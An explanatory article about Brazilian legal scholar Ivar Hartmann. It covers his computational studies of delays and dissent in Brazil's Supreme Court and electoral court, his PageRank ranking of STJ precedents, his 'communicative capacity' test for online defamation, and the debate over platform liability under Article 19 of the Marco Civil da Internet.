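# Ivar Hartmann on artificial intelligence in Brazilian courts, platform regulation and Brazil's AI bill

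## Hartmann's career and his empirical research on Brazilian courts

Ivar Hartmann is a Brazilian law professor who studies courts with statistical and computational methods and writes on online speech, the liability of internet platforms and AI regulation. He is an associate professor at Insper, a private university in São Paulo, and is teaching in the United States in the fall of 2026 as a visiting professor at Notre Dame. According to his Notre Dame Law School faculty profile, *Ivar A. Hartmann*, he earned his first law degree and a master's in public law at the Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul (PUC-RS), then an LL.M. at Harvard and a doctorate at the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ). His doctoral thesis was on disputes over online speech.

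Before Insper, he taught at FGV Direito Rio, the Rio de Janeiro law school of the Getulio Vargas Foundation. He started there in 2012 according to his Insper profile, *Ivar Alberto Glasherster Martins Lange Hartmann*, but in 2013 according to *Ivar Hartmann*, his profile at the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a research body to which he belongs. Both profiles give 2020 as the year he left, and he has been at Insper since 2021. At FGV he coordinated Supremo em Números ("the Supreme Court in numbers"), a project that turned court records into statistics, as well as the school's Data and Decision Sciences Center and its Center for Technology and Society. He has also spoken about his research before the Supreme Court and Congress.

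His empirical work concerns three courts. The Supreme Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal, STF) has eleven justices and rules on constitutional questions. Rosevear, Hartmann and Arguelhes (2024), in *Dissenting Votes on the Brazilian Supreme Court*, divide its work into three functions. It hears abstract challenges to laws, which need no concrete dispute; it is the last court of appeal for concrete cases that raise a constitutional issue; and it is the trial court for some matters, such as criminal charges against members of Congress. The Superior Court of Justice (Superior Tribunal de Justiça, STJ), with 33 justices, is the final court for non-constitutional federal law, which includes most civil, criminal and company law. The Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, TSE) runs elections and judges disputes about them.

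The STF handles so many cases that researchers have good reason to study them quantitatively. In 2017 it received about 102,000 new cases, or 9,293 for each justice's office, and closed about 115,000, according to *Supremo em Ação 2018* (2018), a report by the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of the courts. A scholar who reads fifty famous judgments from such a year cannot tell whether they are typical. Yet research on how the justices vote had concentrated on the direct action of unconstitutionality, an abstract challenge to a law. It is one of 53 kinds of lawsuit that the STF can hear and, by Rosevear and colleagues' count, makes up 1.5% of what the justices decide as a group.

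### Supremo em Números

The project's data come from the case-tracking pages that each court keeps online for lawyers and parties. Each page lists the parties, the reporting justice (*relator*, the justice in charge of the case) and every docket entry (each recorded step from filing to archive). These pages are useful for looking up a single case, but to study all the cases together, the researchers first had to copy every page and turn the contents into structured data, cleaned and organised so that a program can process it.

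Hartmann, Correia Jr. and colleagues (2017) describe the procedure in *Pedidos de Vista no Tribunal Superior Eleitoral*, a study of the TSE. They noticed that each case's web address contained a protocol number made up of a running count followed by the year, so 12010 was the first case of 2010. A program could therefore generate every possible address without using the search form. Between 27 and 31 May 2017 it tried 359,000 addresses for 2006 to 2017. About a third returned no record, and the team rechecked all of these addresses for 2016 on three different days to confirm that they were empty. The rest yielded 235,416 records with 5.4 million docket entries.

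The method depends on courts keeping their records open and clerks wording their entries consistently. Hartmann and colleagues praised the TSE on both counts and criticised other courts for using CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that block automated access. They argued that this violates the 2011 Access to Information Law. The team had to look up thousands of cases by hand for an earlier study of prison sentences. The CNJ (2017), which produces the official statistics, came to accept part of this view. It acknowledged that public and private bodies had already been publishing figures on the STF and affirmed that every branch of government must make its data public.

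FGV Direito Rio published the project's findings in a series of reports. The first, by Joaquim Falcão, Pablo Cerdeira and Diego Werneck Arguelhes (2011), is the usual source for the statement that the STF judges more than 100,000 cases a year. The political scientists Fonseca and Moreira cite it in *Poderes Individuais de Agenda como Instrumento de Negociação Coletiva* (2019) but warn against picturing eleven people deliberating that often. Single justices decide many of the cases, their staff do much of the work, and the court disposes of other cases in blocks. Hartmann's own figures are consistent with this. Since 1988, the average justice has taken part in more than 5,000 group decisions a year, and the justice's office has settled another 6,000 alone.

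Hartmann co-wrote the third report, which was about time and came out in 2014. He also used the database to comment on current affairs. In *O futuro de Eduardo Cunha no Supremo*, a short piece on the criminal inquiry into the politician Eduardo Cunha, he estimated from past inquiries that about a month would pass between the file's arrival on the reporting justice's desk and the next development. This estimate was based on an average, and a politically charged inquiry may well move faster or slower.

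### How one justice can hold up a decision

Hartmann's best-known article on the court grew out of the 2014 report's finding that requests to view (*pedidos de vista*) were uncommon in the STF, but that each one suspended the case for 346 days on average. Any justice whose turn it is to vote may make such a request to get more time to study the file, and the judgment stops until the file comes back. The court's internal rules set a deadline of two sessions, with no penalty for missing it.

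In *Timing Control without Docket Control*, Arguelhes and Hartmann (2017) asked whether the delays had anything to do with studying the file. The title refers to the US Supreme Court's docket control, which is its power to choose which cases to hear. The STF has no equivalent power, and Arguelhes and Hartmann suspected that its justices were using control over when a case ends as an informal substitute. They used custom software to find the requests in the docket entries of a database of more than 1.5 million cases, and an assistant checked hundreds of cases by hand to improve the software.

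If a justice keeps files for a long time because the office is overloaded or slow, the office's other tasks should be slow too. Arguelhes and Hartmann therefore compared the length of the requests with activities affected by workload and efficiency, and found that workload could not explain the delays. A single justice could take a case off the agenda indefinitely. Arguelhes and Hartmann also reported what they called initial evidence that justices acted strategically, apparently waiting for a more favourable political moment or a change in the court's membership.

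In a well-known case on whether companies may donate to election campaigns, Justice Gilmar Mendes asked to view the file in April 2014, when a majority had already formed to ban such donations. He kept it for about a year and a half and openly opposed the ban. Fonseca and Moreira cite this case against the 2017 article, arguing that Mendes wanted to stop the judgment for good and was not waiting for a new colleague. They add that a single appointment would seldom change the outcome for a losing side, because margins of one or two votes are rare in the STF.

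They proposed a different test, based on the order of voting. The reporting justice votes first, the others vote from most junior to most senior, and the court's president votes last. If justices ask for files to study them, requests should be spread evenly along that order. If they want only to block a result, requests should cluster at the end, when the result is clear. If they want to bargain, requests should be most common in the middle, where a justice can guess the outcome and still has colleagues left to persuade. In abstract challenges decided between 1988 and 2015, requests were most likely in the middle.

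This finding corrects the 2017 article more than it refutes it. Bargaining is also a strategic use of the request, and neither paper supports the official purpose, quiet study, as the main motive. The papers also measure different things. Fonseca and Moreira look at who asks, in a small class of constitutional cases, while Arguelhes and Hartmann look at how long justices keep the file, across the whole docket. A justice could ask for the file to bargain and then, when bargaining fails, not return it.

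Later work treats the individual power as established and examines its effects on the court. *Quando um não quer, onze não julgam* (2025), whose title means roughly "when one is unwilling, eleven do not judge", argues that a design in which any justice can prevent a decision favours the status quo and keeps the court from managing its time as an institution. *Agenda, Timing e Defesa da Democracia no STF* (2025) adds that individual powers can also counter delay, since a justice may issue an injunction alone while colleagues stall.

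The TSE study examined the same question at a second court, under some time pressure. In May 2017 the TSE was about to judge whether to annul the 2014 victory of Dilma Rousseff and Michel Temer, by then president, and the press reported that Temer's side hoped for a request to view. Mendes, who presided over the TSE, said that requests there were not usually long. Hartmann and colleagues found 1,141 completed requests in 858 cases, or 1.17% of the cases proper. The requests lasted 67 days on average. The legal limit was 10 days for most of the period and 20, with an extension, from late 2015. Justices missed the first limit in 65% of requests and the second in 47%. Mendes's own 68 requests averaged 83 days.

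Return times varied widely around the average. In 394 instances the file came back within 10 days, while in 206 it took more than 100, including one that took 1,197. The team erred toward shorter times when the records were ambiguous and left out requests that were still open, which tends to remove some of the longest. It could not determine motive from the TSE figures and left that question for further research.

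### Dissenting votes

With Evan Rosevear and Arguelhes, Hartmann next studied when justices vote against the majority. According to theories of judicial behaviour, dissent takes work and may annoy colleagues, which raises the question of why judges do it. Rosevear and colleagues collected all of the roughly 423,000 group decisions the STF made from October 1988 to July 2023. These include decisions by the two five-member panels (*turmas*), which produce nearly 85% of the total and which earlier studies had ignored. A program extracted 2.23 million individual votes.

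Ninety percent of the decisions were unanimous, and only 2.3% of the votes were dissents. Justice Marco Aurélio, who sat from 1990 to 2021, cast two-thirds of the dissents. He dissented in 16.8% of his votes, while the next highest rate, that of Justice André Mendonça, was 2.4%.

To separate the influences on dissent, the authors used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the probability of an outcome while holding the others constant. Some factors came straight from the records, but others required judgment. For example, six legal scholars rated the complexity of each type of lawsuit from 1 to 5. The table gives the main results for the full court, in percentage points, with and without Marco Aurélio's votes.

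| Factor | All justices | Without Marco Aurélio |
|---|---|---|
| The vote is Marco Aurélio's | +18.9 | – |
| The reporting justice presides over the court | +13.0 | +2.8 |
| Someone requested to view the case | +4.9 | +3.9 |
| Televised session | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Reporting justice and voter owe their seats to the same president of Brazil | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| A majority has already formed | −1.1 | −0.4 |
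| The voter is a woman | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| The voter had never been a judge before | −2.1 | −1.7 |

These effects are small in absolute terms but large relative to the base rate of dissent, which is about 4% of votes in the full court and a little under 2% without Marco Aurélio. For example, the STF has broadcast its full sessions on television since 2002, and the associated rise of one percentage point is a large change at such low rates. The result on careers surprised the authors. In civil law countries, where judges usually rise through a professional corps, scholars expect career judges to avoid open disagreement, but in the full court career judges dissented more than colleagues from outside the judiciary.

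Workload had little effect, which is surprising for a court with so many cases. Rosevear and colleagues suggest that clerks absorb the pressure, or that the court long ago adapted its procedures to mass litigation. *Explaining Dissent*, an earlier comparison with the US Supreme Court, also found that differences between individual justices explained dissent better than workload did.

The second column of the table, which excludes Marco Aurélio, deserves more attention than the article gives it. The authors report that justices are less likely to oppose a reporting justice appointed by the same president, but in the second column that effect changes sign for the full court. The apparent doubling of dissent in the panels after the 2004 judicial reform, which gave the STF tools for turning away repetitive appeals, also almost disappears. The effects of television, requests to view and a judicial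 career remain. The model describes tendencies better than it predicts votes. Without Marco Aurélio, it correctly identifies fewer than one in a hundred dissents.

Lopes (2019) independently tested the effect of voting order, using the variation in the sequence of votes from case to case as a kind of natural experiment. He concluded that justices dissent less once a majority exists. A later vote cannot then change the result, so a justice who disagrees gains little by saying so. The 2024 figures are consistent with this for the full court but suggest the opposite for the five-member panels.

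The authors name other weak points. Their program could not handle 1,717 rulings in which a trial had stopped and resumed after some justices had retired, and they think these rulings were more political than average. Only three women had sat on the court, so an effect of gender is hard to separate from their individual habits. The labels "progressive" and "conservative" come from earlier scholars and remain in dispute. Since 2016 the STF has decided 82% of its group cases in the Virtual Plenary, an online system in which justices post their votes over several days without meeting. Because the reporting justice chooses which cases go there, a lower rate of dissent may reflect the choice of cases rather than the format.

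### Ranking precedents in the STJ

Hartmann's other large study examined the decisions that judges cite rather than how they vote. With José Luiz Nunes, a researcher at FGV and at the Catholic University in Rio, he asked which precedents are most influential in the STJ's corporate law. Brazilian textbook writers rely on their own judgment of which precedents are important. Nunes and Hartmann wanted a measure that anyone could repeat, and published it in *Artificial Intelligence and Law* in 2022.

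Insper's *Análise de redes revela jurisprudência do STJ* (2021) describes how researchers built a citation network from all 282,040 of the STJ's corporate law opinions from 2008 to 2018. The STJ kept no list of the precedents cited in each opinion, so the researchers read 80 decisions in full and marked every citation by hand. They used this sample to calibrate a program that found citations in the remaining text. In the network, each decision is a point and each citation is an arrow from the newer decision to the older one.

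Counting citations treats them all alike, so the study also scored decisions with measures from web search, including PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine. In PageRank, a citation counts for more when it comes from a decision that others cite often. Suppose there are five decisions, A to E. Each starts with one point and divides its whole score equally among the decisions it cites.

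| Decision | Year | Cites | Times cited | Score | Share of all points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2005 | none | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| B | 2006 | none | 2 | 2 | 0.22 |
| C | 2008 | A | 2 | 2 | 0.22 |
| D | 2010 | B and C | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| E | 2012 | B and C | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |

D and E each pass half a point to B and half a point to C, which brings both to 2. C then passes its 2 points to A, which ends with 3. A has fewer citations than B or C but ranks first by weighted score, because its one citation comes from a decision that others rely on. The real PageRank works on the same principle, but it passes on only part of each score and repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

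After setting aside the *súmulas*, short official statements of settled case law, the researchers found that the top-ranked decisions concerned telephone lines. Customers who bought a landline under an old type of contract could become shareholders of the telephone company, and many had sued. Three clusters of decisions on this theme accounted for 28.9% of all the cases with citations. The highest-ranked decision, from 2007, was not the first on the issue, contrary to the common assumption that the earliest ruling becomes the leading one.

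Each repetition of the telephone dispute added citations to the same few decisions, so the ranking measures how often the STJ used a ruling. A ruling that changed company law but rarely came up again would rank low. The results also depend on which cases the study covered. Nunes and Hartmann followed the court's own subject labels, which put a consumer dispute under corporate law, while many disputes between companies go to private arbitration and never reach the STJ. And 80 hand-read decisions are a small sample for judging how well a program finds citations in more than a quarter of a million.

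*An Exploratory Analysis of Precedent Relevance in the Brazilian Supreme Court Rulings* had already used this approach to trace citations through 1,152,963 STF decisions, and De Souza, Finger and colleagues later compared several such ranking measures for the same court. Domingos Júnior and Bertini Junior continue to build networks of this kind in *Estimating the Relevance of Judicial Precedents Through Jurimetrics and Complex Network Analysis*.

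Methods for reading the text have changed more. Nunes and Hartmann's program looked for references to other cases but did not analyze the surrounding text, so it could not distinguish precedents the court followed from those it rejected. *Empirical analysis of binding precedent efficiency in Brazilian Supreme Court* (2024) instead uses a machine to classify cases, to study whether the binding precedents introduced in 2004 relieved the STF of repetitive litigation. Large language models can now follow written instructions to extract the citations, outcome and stated reasons from a judgment, without a program tailored to one court's phrasing, but researchers still need to read a sample by hand to know how often the model is wrong.

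## A test for online speech disputes and rules for content moderation

Hartmann's theory of online speech also grew out of court records. A Brazilian who sues over an insulting post sets the author's constitutional right to freedom of expression against the target's constitutional right to honour or image. Legal scholars almost unanimously tell judges to settle such conflicts by balancing (*ponderação*), or weighing one right against the other on the facts of the case. For his doctoral thesis, *Manifestação, honra e ódio na internet*, Hartmann (2018) examined trial judgments from the Rio de Janeiro state court for 2013 to 2015 and found that the judges largely ignored this advice. He also found that the STF's justices passed up chances to set guidelines for trial judges in the rulings that account for 70% of the court's citations to precedent on speech.

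In response, the thesis proposes that courts stay out of disputes in which the target can answer the speaker without help, and that platforms and their users do most of the policing of online speech. The panel that approved the thesis in February 2018 included Luís Roberto Barroso, an STF justice, and Ingo Sarlet, a constitutional scholar who soon afterwards wrote with Hartmann about platforms.

### Why the law punishes defamation

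*Liberdade de expressão e capacidade comunicativa* (Hartmann, 2018) develops the first proposal as an article. Hartmann sees two possible reasons for defamation law. One is that a statement's content may be harmful because it is unfair or false. Brazilian courts can award damages for harm to reputation even when the statement is not false, while in the United States a public figure must prove both falsehood and bad faith. The other reason is unequal power to reach an audience, which Hartmann calls communicative capacity (*capacidade comunicativa*). A newspaper, for example, can persuade far more people than the person it accuses. He suggests that lawmakers may have meant only to stop newspapers and large organisations from criticising people who could not reply, not to stop citizens from criticising one another.

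He separates the two reasons for defamation law by imagining a society where space and attention are not scarce and anyone can get a message to everyone at once. The first reason would remain, since press reports could still be unfair or false, but the second would disappear because an accusation would reach no more people than the denial.

Until the mid-1990s judges did not need to choose between these reasons, because nearly every defendant was a media company or a public figure and a judge could assume that the speaker had an advantage. The internet then gave ordinary people an audience, and they became defendants too. Hartmann claims only that Brazil is much closer to equality than it was two decades earlier, not that the imagined society has arrived. Attention is still scarce even though space no longer is, and he thinks the platforms' opaque algorithms make the problem worse.

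In the article, Hartmann also argues against protecting honour as a separate legal interest. Brazilian law lists it among the personality rights, which protect interests such as reputation, likeness and privacy. Hartmann distinguishes honour from image, by which he means a person's standing in the community. Image is the net result of everyone's opinions, including hostile ones, so a court that suppressed all the hostile opinions would leave only compliments. He argues that honour is a claim to deference. He relies on the legal historian James Whitman, who traced the German law of insult from noblemen's duels to the Nazi period, when the regime extended its protection to ordinary "Aryan" Germans. Hartmann would therefore read the Constitution's mention of honour as only a qualifier of image and strike down statutes that protect honour separately.

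This history is weaker support than the argument about audiences. A right that began as a privilege of noblemen may now protect a domestic worker from humiliation by an employer, and Hartmann calls his contrast between European and American attitudes simplistic. His test does not depend on the history, because it applies equally to claims about image.

### The test

Hartmann adds a stage before balancing. Put in order, his rules give the following procedure:

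1. The judge asks whether the statement was public. If the defendant made it secretly, or in a closed group to which the target did not belong, the test does not apply and the judge goes straight to balancing.
2. The judge asks whether the target was a minor. A child's large audience cannot count against the child, so here too the judge goes to balancing.
3. In all other cases the judge compares the two parties' communicative capacity, presuming that members of historically oppressed minorities have less of it.
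4. If the target's capacity equals or exceeds the speaker's, the judge rejects the claim without assessing what the speaker said.
5. If the speaker has the advantage, the judge balances the two rights in the usual way, and the target may still lose.

The article is inconsistent about how much more power a speaker must have before sanctions are allowed. Its introduction would allow them only against a speaker with much greater power than the target, but the test itself depends on whether the target's capacity is equal or greater. A speaker with 1,200 followers who insults someone with 1,000 would be protected from sanctions under the first wording but not under the second. Hartmann's examples fit the first wording better, since he warns against treating every numerical gap alike. The English abstract also contradicts the Portuguese text by allowing balancing when the parties are equal.

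In an invented case, a national newspaper with 400,000 subscribers reports that Paulo, a bookkeeper with 200 followers, stole from his employer. Paulo cannot reach a comparable audience, so the judge examines the report and weighs the newspaper's freedom against his reputation. Paulo could still lose, for instance if the report is accurate and the public has good reason to know.

In a second invented case, Carlos makes the same accusation against his neighbour Renato in a public post. Carlos has 900 followers, Renato has 1,000, and many of them know both men. Renato loses at once, even if the accusation is false. Hartmann accepts this. He expects and wants some speech that everyone now considers illegal to escape judicial restriction, because he believes the state should judge opinions only to correct distortions in the power to spread them. But equal reach doesn't give Renato an equal chance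 of being believed. He can deny the theft to the same people, but he cannot give them an impartial finding that it never happened, as a court could.

If Carlos had accused a woman with the same following, the judge would instead presume that she was at a disadvantage and consider the merits of her claim, because Hartmann counts women among historically oppressed minorities. If she had accused Carlos, the presumption would protect her from his lawsuit unless her advantage was glaring. The test therefore screens out fewer claims than the basic comparison suggests, and the outcome will often depend on who the parties are rather than on their audiences.

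### Measuring capacity

Hartmann says a judge can count followers, readers and subscribers, as well as reactions to the offending post and to the reply. The judge can also ask whether the press routinely repeats what a person says, or whether a group could afford a full-page advertisement to answer a headline. Money is relevant but not decisive, since someone with little money may have a large following. The test considers the audience a person reaches on average rather than their potential audience, because anyone online could in theory reach billions.

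He admits that the concept is not objective, but replies that tax law has long used a similar standard, economic capacity, and that judges already estimate audiences when they assess damages. One Rio judge, for example, noted that a defendant's posts had received six and four likes. The same comparison would apply to the right of reply, so a celebrity with 10 million followers could no longer demand space in a municipal newspaper that prints 5,000 copies.

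Hartmann bases the test on the Constitution. Article 5 guarantees equality, free expression, the right of reply and the protection of honour and image, and Article 1 lists citizenship, human dignity and political pluralism among the foundations of the Republic. He argues that, together, these provisions give free expression priority when the parties can reach an audience on equal terms. The target is injured in such cases, but the injury does not touch the essential core of the right. None of these provisions mentions communicative capacity, so judges would have to adopt the test by interpretation. They would also have to reconcile it with the constitutional guarantee of access to the courts, which Hartmann's article does not discuss.

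### Hard cases

Hartmann makes an exception to his rule about averages for posts that spread far beyond their author's usual audience. When the lawsuit concerns the viral post itself, the judge measures the speaker's capacity by the reach that post achieved. Few targets can match that reach, so most such cases would go on to balancing. The exception protects the target but leaves authors unsure of their legal position. Someone with 300 followers who insults an equal is safe from a lawsuit at first, but can lose that protection two days later if strangers have shared the post.

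A reply may also never reach the people who saw the attack. Hartmann says that courts should step in when the target cannot reach the same audience in a similar way, which suggests that audience overlap matters. He applies this idea to a dispute between the feminist magazine *AzMina*, which had 127,000 Facebook followers, and a user it had criticised for sexism. The user had commented on the magazine's own page, so everyone who read its answer could also see his comment just above it. Hartmann adds that the judge should follow an exchange across networks and the press. But he gives no rule for two people with equally large and entirely separate followings, whom a judge comparing follower counts would treat as equals. To apply his principle, the judge would have to find out who saw the reply, which is much harder than counting followers.

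A case from São Paulo shows how the exceptions work. A man told a WhatsApp group that he regularly had sex with a woman who was not a member. In January 2017 the state appeals court upheld an award of damages to her without citing precedent or doing any balancing. Neither party was a public figure, so comparing their audiences alone would have ended her claim. Hartmann concludes that the claim should still be decided on the merits, because the group was closed, the woman may have been a minor when the messages began, and if she was an adult, the presumption for oppressed minorities would help her. His objection is to the court's reasoning, and he offers the test as an extra protection against arbitrary judgments.

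Hartmann agrees with the legal theorists Catharine MacKinnon and Jeremy Waldron that hate speech damages equality, but he rejects their remedy of prohibiting it based on its content, because a prohibition does nothing to increase a minority's capacity to speak. Its vague boundaries also discourage lawful speech, and members of the majority can use it against their critics. It leaves the decision to a judiciary that has the same inequalities as the rest of society. Under his test, the judge compares the capacity of the groups involved as well as that of the individuals. When the target belongs to a minority, the presumption of lower capacity usually allows the judge to consider the merits.

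A small company could overcome the presumption if Jean Wyllys, a member of Congress with 633,000 Twitter followers, accused it of homophobia. Hartmann also discusses Kéfera, a YouTuber who complained about a taxi driver to her 10 million followers. Many of them threatened to kill him, and a court ordered her to pay compensation. Hartmann says that if taxi drivers had mounted a national campaign in his defence, the judge should have compared her capacity with that of the drivers as a group.

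He distinguishes organised campaigns of this kind from scattered responses without impact, but this omits hate speech that comes from thousands of small accounts that do not coordinate, as it often does. Their combined volume may overwhelm a target, though no single author has an advantage. The presumption helps if the target belongs to a minority, but only by allowing lawsuits against the authors one at a time.

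This rests on an optimistic view of debate. Hartmann expects intolerant ideas to lose when communicative power is not extremely unequal, and he cites a rise in Brazilian support for same-sex marriage from 25% to 42% in six years. This evidence is thin because he attributes the change to education, the figures do not separate the effect of equal audiences from other causes, and the news story he took them from had a headline saying Brazilians had become more conservative.

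The article has only one sentence on criminal cases, under which an imbalance of capacity would become a necessary element of crimes of expression. In his thesis, Hartmann leaves criminal law aside but acknowledges that his proposals would change it noticeably. One difficulty is that a civil judge can presume that a minority plaintiff has less capacity, whereas a prosecutor normally has to prove every element of a crime.

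Hartmann thinks judges may cite communicative capacity to justify decisions they would have made anyway, as he believes they now do with balancing and human dignity. He therefore wants empirical studies to follow any adoption of the test. Sarlet added a reservation in his own name to the article he wrote with Hartmann. He argued that power has many dimensions, so courts should apply the criterion cautiously and generally not on its own.

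### Platforms as rule-makers

If judges stay out of most disputes, other people will settle them. Platforms already moderate content, deciding whether users' posts stay online, are restricted or are removed, on a scale that no court could match. In *Let the users be the filter?*, Hartmann (2017) had considered crowdsourced filtering, in which users pick out abusive posts themselves, as a way for platforms to avoid liability. The second proposal of the thesis gives users a leading role in what Hartmann calls a new kind of self-regulation, in which platforms and users cooperate to define abusive speech, find it and act against it. Unlike ordinary self-regulation, in which a company writes and enforces its own rules, this depends on users wanting to govern themselves and being able to do so.

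Sarlet and Hartmann (2019), in *Direitos Fundamentais e Direito Privado*, ask what limits the Constitution places on the companies. They begin with the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea that software regulates behaviour as law does. A person can break a law and face punishment later, but if a social network's software blocked all posts between midnight and six in the morning, no user could break that rule. The companies also set written rules, which often forbid lawful speech because advertisers prefer a pleasant setting. Users or automated filters flag a post, and a reviewer, often a contractor in India or the Philippines, decides whether it stays. Sarlet and Hartmann compare this work to that of a trial judge.

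Constitutional rights can apply to such a company in two ways. Under direct effect, a user whose post the company deleted can invoke freedom of expression against it in court, even if no statute covers the matter. Under the state's duty to protect, the Constitution binds public authorities, and the legislature must pass laws that protect users neither too little nor too much. Brazilian courts have accepted direct effect in other settings. The STF, for example, applied the right to a defence to a private association that had removed a member.

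Sarlet and Hartmann make the duty to protect the general rule for platforms and keep direct effect for specific cases. These are cases in which a platform uses its superior position to violate the core of a right such as free expression, and above all those in which it plainly violates human dignity. They take from other Brazilian scholars four considerations that favour direct effect or shape how courts should apply it:

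- The company has far more power than the user.
- The user's interest is personal, while the company's is commercial.
- Respect for political and cultural diversity is at stake, as when Facebook suspended users for sharing photographs of partly unclothed Aboriginal people.
- The dispute is closely connected to public debate.

Nearly every dispute between a user and a large network meets the first two conditions, and many meet the fourth. If those were enough, direct effect would become the rule rather than the exception. The main limit is therefore the requirement that the abuse reach the core of a right, and the article leaves courts to decide where that core lies. Elsewhere, the article does refer to a *prima facie* direct effect in relations between platforms and users in general.

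The authors favour regulated self-regulation, in which companies moderate posts day to day under outside control. Judges would decide exemplary cases that companies could then apply across their networks, rather than review each deletion. This fits the capacity test, under which a court stays out of a quarrel between two equal users but has a reason to intervene between a user and a platform because the two are unequal. For similar reasons the authors approved of Article 19 of the Marco Civil, which made platforms liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a court order.

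### Duties of procedure

In *A new framework for online content moderation*, Hartmann (2020) turns from who should moderate content to how they should do it. He compares how societies identified and countered abusive speech before the internet with how they do so today, to show that lawmakers, lawyers and judges still rely on outdated assumptions about communication. He then outlines a framework of procedural rules, but says little about the standards for weighing speech against other rights. Procedural rules govern how a company decides whether a post should stay up, without settling the outcome.

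Leal and Vasconcelos, in *Da espiral do silêncio à barbárie digital* (2025), attribute five duties to Hartmann:

- The platform must notify a user whose content it removes and identify the rule the user broke.
- It must offer an accessible and working channel for contesting the removal.
- Its moderation rules must be transparent.
- A user who disagrees with its decision must be able to take the matter to court.
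- It must publish regular transparency reports, which help outsiders monitor policy and detect abuse.

They credit the list to a 2020 work by Hartmann, but their bibliography includes only one from that year, an article on pandemic misinformation that he wrote with Matheus Iunes. The duties match the framework's procedural approach, though their exact source is uncertain.

All the individual remedies on this list are for people whose posts the platform removed, so they don't help the target of a post whose complaint the platform rejected. In the invented case above, Renato could not get a judge to examine the accusation of theft, and if the platform left the post online, he would have no right to a reasoned answer or an appeal. Requiring platforms to explain why they reject a complaint would partly solve this problem without asking a court to judge the speech.

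Leal and Vasconcelos adopt the duties but draw their own conclusions. They start from the "spiral of silence", Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory that people who believe they hold a minority opinion keep quiet for fear of isolation. They argue that abuse and coordinated attacks silence people online. If they are right, follower counts overstate some targets' ability to reply, because someone driven offline by threats cannot use a large audience.

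They also object to private moderation more strongly than Hartmann does. They think platforms usurp the work of judges by deciding on their own whether to remove defamatory posts, and that the law should give platforms responsibilities similar to those of broadcasters. Hartmann wants judges to hear fewer of these disputes, and he and Sarlet considered it futile to apply legal concepts from the age of mass media to social networks.

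## Platform liability, the Fake News Bill and court orders against disinformation

Hartmann's test concerns lawsuits between users. Victims often want the platform to pay as well, because they cannot identify the author or because the company could have stopped the post from spreading. From 2014 to 2025, their success depended mainly on Article 19 of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's general law on internet rights and duties.

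### How Article 19 worked

Suppose someone opens a fake profile in a woman's name and uses it to insult her relatives. Under Article 19, her case against the social network went through four steps:

1. She reported the profile. The network could remove it under its own rules, but owed her nothing if it refused.
2. She asked a judge for a removal order, usually as an urgent preliminary measure.
3. If the judge found the profile unlawful, the order had to identify the exact material and give the network a deadline.
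4. If the network obeyed, it owed no damages for what the profile said. If it disobeyed, she could claim damages from it.

The rule on platform liability had two exceptions. Victims of leaked intimate images only had to notify the platform under Article 21, and copyright had its own regime. The person behind the profile was always liable.

The law had previously been stricter for platforms. Toranzo (2022), in *Redes sociais perderiam R$ 23 bilhões em valor de mercado*, reports Hartmann's explanation that under the STJ's case law, a network that ignored a private notice could have to compensate the victim jointly with the author. Lawyers call this notice and takedown.

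In March 2023 the STF held a two-day public hearing on Article 19. Hartmann did not speak on the second day, but several speakers that day addressed arguments he had made. According to the transcript in ITS Rio's *Vozes da Regulação* (2023), Marcelo Guedes Nunes of the Brazilian Jurimetrics Association had studied more than 9,000 lawsuits in five states from 2009 to 2019. After 2014 the number of suits grew more slowly, the median time to judgment fell from three years to thirteen months, and more plaintiffs sued the people who had written the posts. Nunes called the Marco Civil one of the most successful public policies he had studied. But lawsuits may also have grown more slowly because victims had given up, which a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out.

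Patrícia Peck Pinheiro, a lawyer who opposed the rule, told the same hearing that platforms paid little for disobeying court orders. She said fines were generally about 1,000 reais a day for at most 30 days, and damages were between 10,000 and 20,000 reais. In 180 of 290 recent rulings on removal, the platform had said it could not comply for technical reasons.

### The 2025 ruling

Article 19 reached the STF through two appeals that the court had chosen to settle the law for all similar cases. In the law firm BMA's summary, Theme 987 concerned whether the article was constitutional, and Theme 533 concerned whether a company hosting a site must monitor its content and remove offensive material without a judge's involvement. Justice Dias Toffoli, who was in charge of Theme 987, wanted to strike the article down and apply the notice rule of Article 21 instead, according to CELE, a research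 centre on freedom of expression in Buenos Aires.

The court did not go that far. On 26 June 2025 it held by 8 votes to 3 that Article 19 of the Marco Civil was partly unconstitutional, and it set rules to apply until Congress passes a new law. Under these rules, the conditions for platform liability depend on the content. The human rights organisation ARTIGO 19 (2025), named after Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, analysed the decision in a technical note.

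| Content | When the platform becomes liable |
|---|---|
| Defamation and other crimes against honour | It disobeys a court order |
| Email, closed video or voice meetings, private messages | It disobeys a court order |
| Other crimes and unlawful acts, and accounts reported as fake | It ignores a notice |
| Copies of a post that a court has already found offensive | It ignores a notice; the victim needs no new order |
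| Paid advertisements, boosted posts and networks of bots | The law presumes liability even without a notice, unless the platform shows that it acted diligently and in reasonable time |
| Especially serious crimes that circulate on a large scale | It fails systematically to prevent or remove such content |

The especially serious crimes are attacks on democracy, terrorism, encouragement of suicide or self-harm, incitement to discrimination, crimes against women because they are women, sexual and other serious crimes against children and vulnerable people, and human trafficking. A platform must remove such material without waiting for a notice or a court order. A single post left online does not prove a systemic failure, but a platform that ignores a notice about the post becomes liable for it.

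The court also ruled out strict liability, under which a platform would pay regardless of fault. It required platforms to set up complaint channels, give users a fair procedure and publish annual transparency reports.

### Hartmann's case for the court-order rule

Hartmann approved of Article 19 in his 2019 article with Sarlet and defended it at length while the STF case was pending. In *Economic Analysis of the Responsibility of Social Networks*, Hartmann, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) argue that judging speech depends on context, so any system that reviews millions of posts will make mistakes. If a platform must pay only when it leaves up unlawful posts, it will protect itself by taking down more lawful ones.

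Unpredictable courts make this worse. Under notice and takedown, a company has to guess how a judge would later rule. The Rio trial judges Hartmann had studied weighed the competing rights or cited any case law in only half of their rulings on speech. A cautious company would therefore delete whatever it was unsure about.

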